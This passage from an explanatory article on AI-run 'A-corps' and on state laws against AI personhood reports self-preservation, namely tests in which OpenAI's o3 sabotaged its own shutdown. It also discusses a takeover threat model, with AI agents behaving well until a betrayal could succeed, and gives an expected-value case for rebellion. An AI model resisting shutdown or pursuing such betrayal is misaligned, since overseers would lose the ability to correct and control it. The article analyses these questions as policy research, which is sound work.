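Arbel and colleagues also propose training AI agents as parts of an A-corp, so that training would favour agents that protect the A-corp's resources. This could make agents more responsive to liability, but it would also reward any offence that the simulated courts failed to detect.

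### Owners who put in too little capital

The argument is weakest when an A-corp has little to lose. Suppose one that arranges freight can save 5,000 a year by skipping safety checks, but skipping them creates a 10% chance each year of a fire that does 400,000 of damage. The expected damage is 40,000 a year, so the checks are well worth their cost.

With 100,000 in assets, the A-corp expects to lose 10,000 a year in damages (10% × 100,000) if it skips the checks, so it carries them out. If the owner divides the same business and money equally among five A-corps, each saves 1,000 by skipping the checks and has a 2% chance of causing a fire, which would cost it the 20,000 it owns. Its expected loss is only 400, so all five skip the checks. This can happen even if each A-corp is perfectly coherent and responds to liability exactly as the theory predicts.

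Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage such splitting. They also expect customers in important transactions to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the damage they might cause. But software could make registration very cheap, and careful customers protect only themselves.

The proposal allows courts to hold the owner of an underfunded A-corp personally liable. This gives a wealthy owner a reason to fund it properly, but after the harm occurs, the victim must also convince a court that the owner should pay. Personal liability has no effect if the owner has no money either. Shavell's analysis would suggest requiring minimum capital or insurance, but Arbel and colleagues set no minimum for either.

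### Their replies to three objections

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and disappointment, which AI agents may not. Arbel and colleagues make no claim about feelings. They answer that an agent needs only to behave as if it had goals and to change its plans when the penalties change. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties.

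This is a good answer to the objection that the proposal treats software as a person, but it leaves open whether an AI agent's goals are stable enough for liability to influence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Some models resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. It may equally mean that a model's apparent goals depend on a few words in its instructions, in which case liability would have no lasting goal to act on.

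Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to betray people safely, and that A-corps would help it gather the resources to do so. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and seize what an A-corp holds. They also argue that a lawful way to become richer would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profited from the legal order would have reason to defend it.

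These replies are more convincing about small offences than about a betrayal that could succeed. An A-corp worth 10 million can lose no more than 10 million. If it rebels with an even chance of gaining 50 million or losing everything, it gains 20 million on average. Seizure also requires a court that can still enforce its orders. Other A-corps might help, but not if they ran on the same model and reached the same conclusion at the same time. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps can solve this problem alone.

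The third objection is that people might gradually lose power as A-corps controlled more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

This reply assumes that voters and legislators would remain independent of the A-corps they regulated. Ordinary companies have helped write laws that protected their managers from takeovers, and richer A-corps could afford more lobbying. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes no position on whether corporate-style personhood would make AI agents safer or let them concentrate power.

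The proposal also has difficulty meeting both this objection and the one about incentives at once. If owners take most of the profits, people keep the wealth, but the AI managers have less reason to fear liability. If the AI managers control most of the profits, liability may influence them more, but people give up control of the wealth.

### Earlier proposals and warnings

Lawyers had for a decade been discussing companies run by software. Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American company law already made them possible. A person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement requiring it to do whatever a program decided, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company that nobody owned. The A-corp, by contrast, always has a human owner whom a court can find.

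Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), wanted to ban such companies. According to Arbel and colleagues, he thought they would mainly be useful for crime, and doubted that regulation would work because they could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny unregistered A-corps access to American customers and computing time. These restrictions would affect businesses that need lawful customers and suppliers more than criminals who do not. Naming an owner would help against criminals only if the registry could detect people who lent their names to someone else.

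The law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected software to take over first in subsidiaries with very limited tasks. Their summary, *Self-Driving Corporations?*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, argues that once machines replace human directors, company law should focus less on costs inside the firm and more on harm to outsiders. They suggest assessing the controlling software in advance and making the company strictly liable for what it does, with compulsory insurance.

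Their alternative is to make each shareholder liable for such harm in proportion to their shares, without limit. If one of the five freight A-corps had 20,000 and caused 400,000 of damage, the shareholders would owe the remaining 380,000, and someone with 2% of the shares would owe 7,600. If the owner who had split the business to save money could pay, he would gain nothing from the split. Unlike a partner in a DAO, a small shareholder would not risk having to pay the whole debt.

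Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would go further than the A-corp by letting a sufficiently advanced AI become a legal person and manage a firm in its own name. He would allow this only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations can do more harm to society. He would also require federal registration, sufficient capital, and rules for removing AI managers.

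In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel borrows ideas from corporate governance but does not propose a new corporation. He argues that getting an AI system to serve its user is the problem company lawyers call agency costs, and that getting it to serve society is the problem they call corporate purpose. He applied one corporate idea, several tiers of governance, to AI systems and reports better control and performance than with a single agent. Later experiments by Shen and colleagues give reason for caution because some of their teams achieved better business results than a single agent but followed ethical rules less well.

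### Laws against AI personhood

Four American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho's law, from July 2022, was the first in the country, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. North Dakota followed in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023), and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's became law in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

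Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two of these laws, Idaho's and Utah's, as reactions to campaigns for the legal rights of animals and nature. The two laws stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising animals, nature or AI as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

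Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar laws. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills since 2022, including the four that passed them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one 94 to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill was still before the legislature in June, according to the tracker Ungovr.

Tennessee's law would not obviously prohibit an A-corp. The law as passed only defines the word "person", and according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the definition excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines but still includes corporations. In an A-corp, the person would be the company, not the AI agents running it. Arbel and colleagues also cite the DAO laws of two states, Tennessee and Wyoming, as a precedent. The sponsors of the Tennessee bill did have AI managers in mind, since the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot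 CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the appointment of robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill.

Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin threaten the proposal more directly. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, the bills would stop AI systems from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. An A-corp could still own the property, but a court might decide that an AI agent with the A-corp's main key held corporate office.

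Under ordinary company law, A-corps would need a new statute for AI agents to run them openly. Delaware requires directors to be human beings, and Rhee finds the same rule for managers of American corporations generally. Other kinds of firm, such as limited liability companies, can have another company as their manager. An AI system cannot hold that post itself because it is not a legal person, though it may make the decisions in practice.

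Supporters of the bans on AI personhood want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gave the example of a company that blames a car crash on its self-driving system, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). But a ban would not stop a company from putting its cars in a subsidiary with too few assets to pay a court judgment.

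None of the bans expires automatically or provides for a scientific review. The Regulatory Review suggests that legislators make the bans expire after ten years unless renewed, or require reconsideration if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI minds has materially changed. The A-corp does not depend on whether AI systems have minds, so a legislature that wanted to allow it would need a different reason to reconsider its ban.
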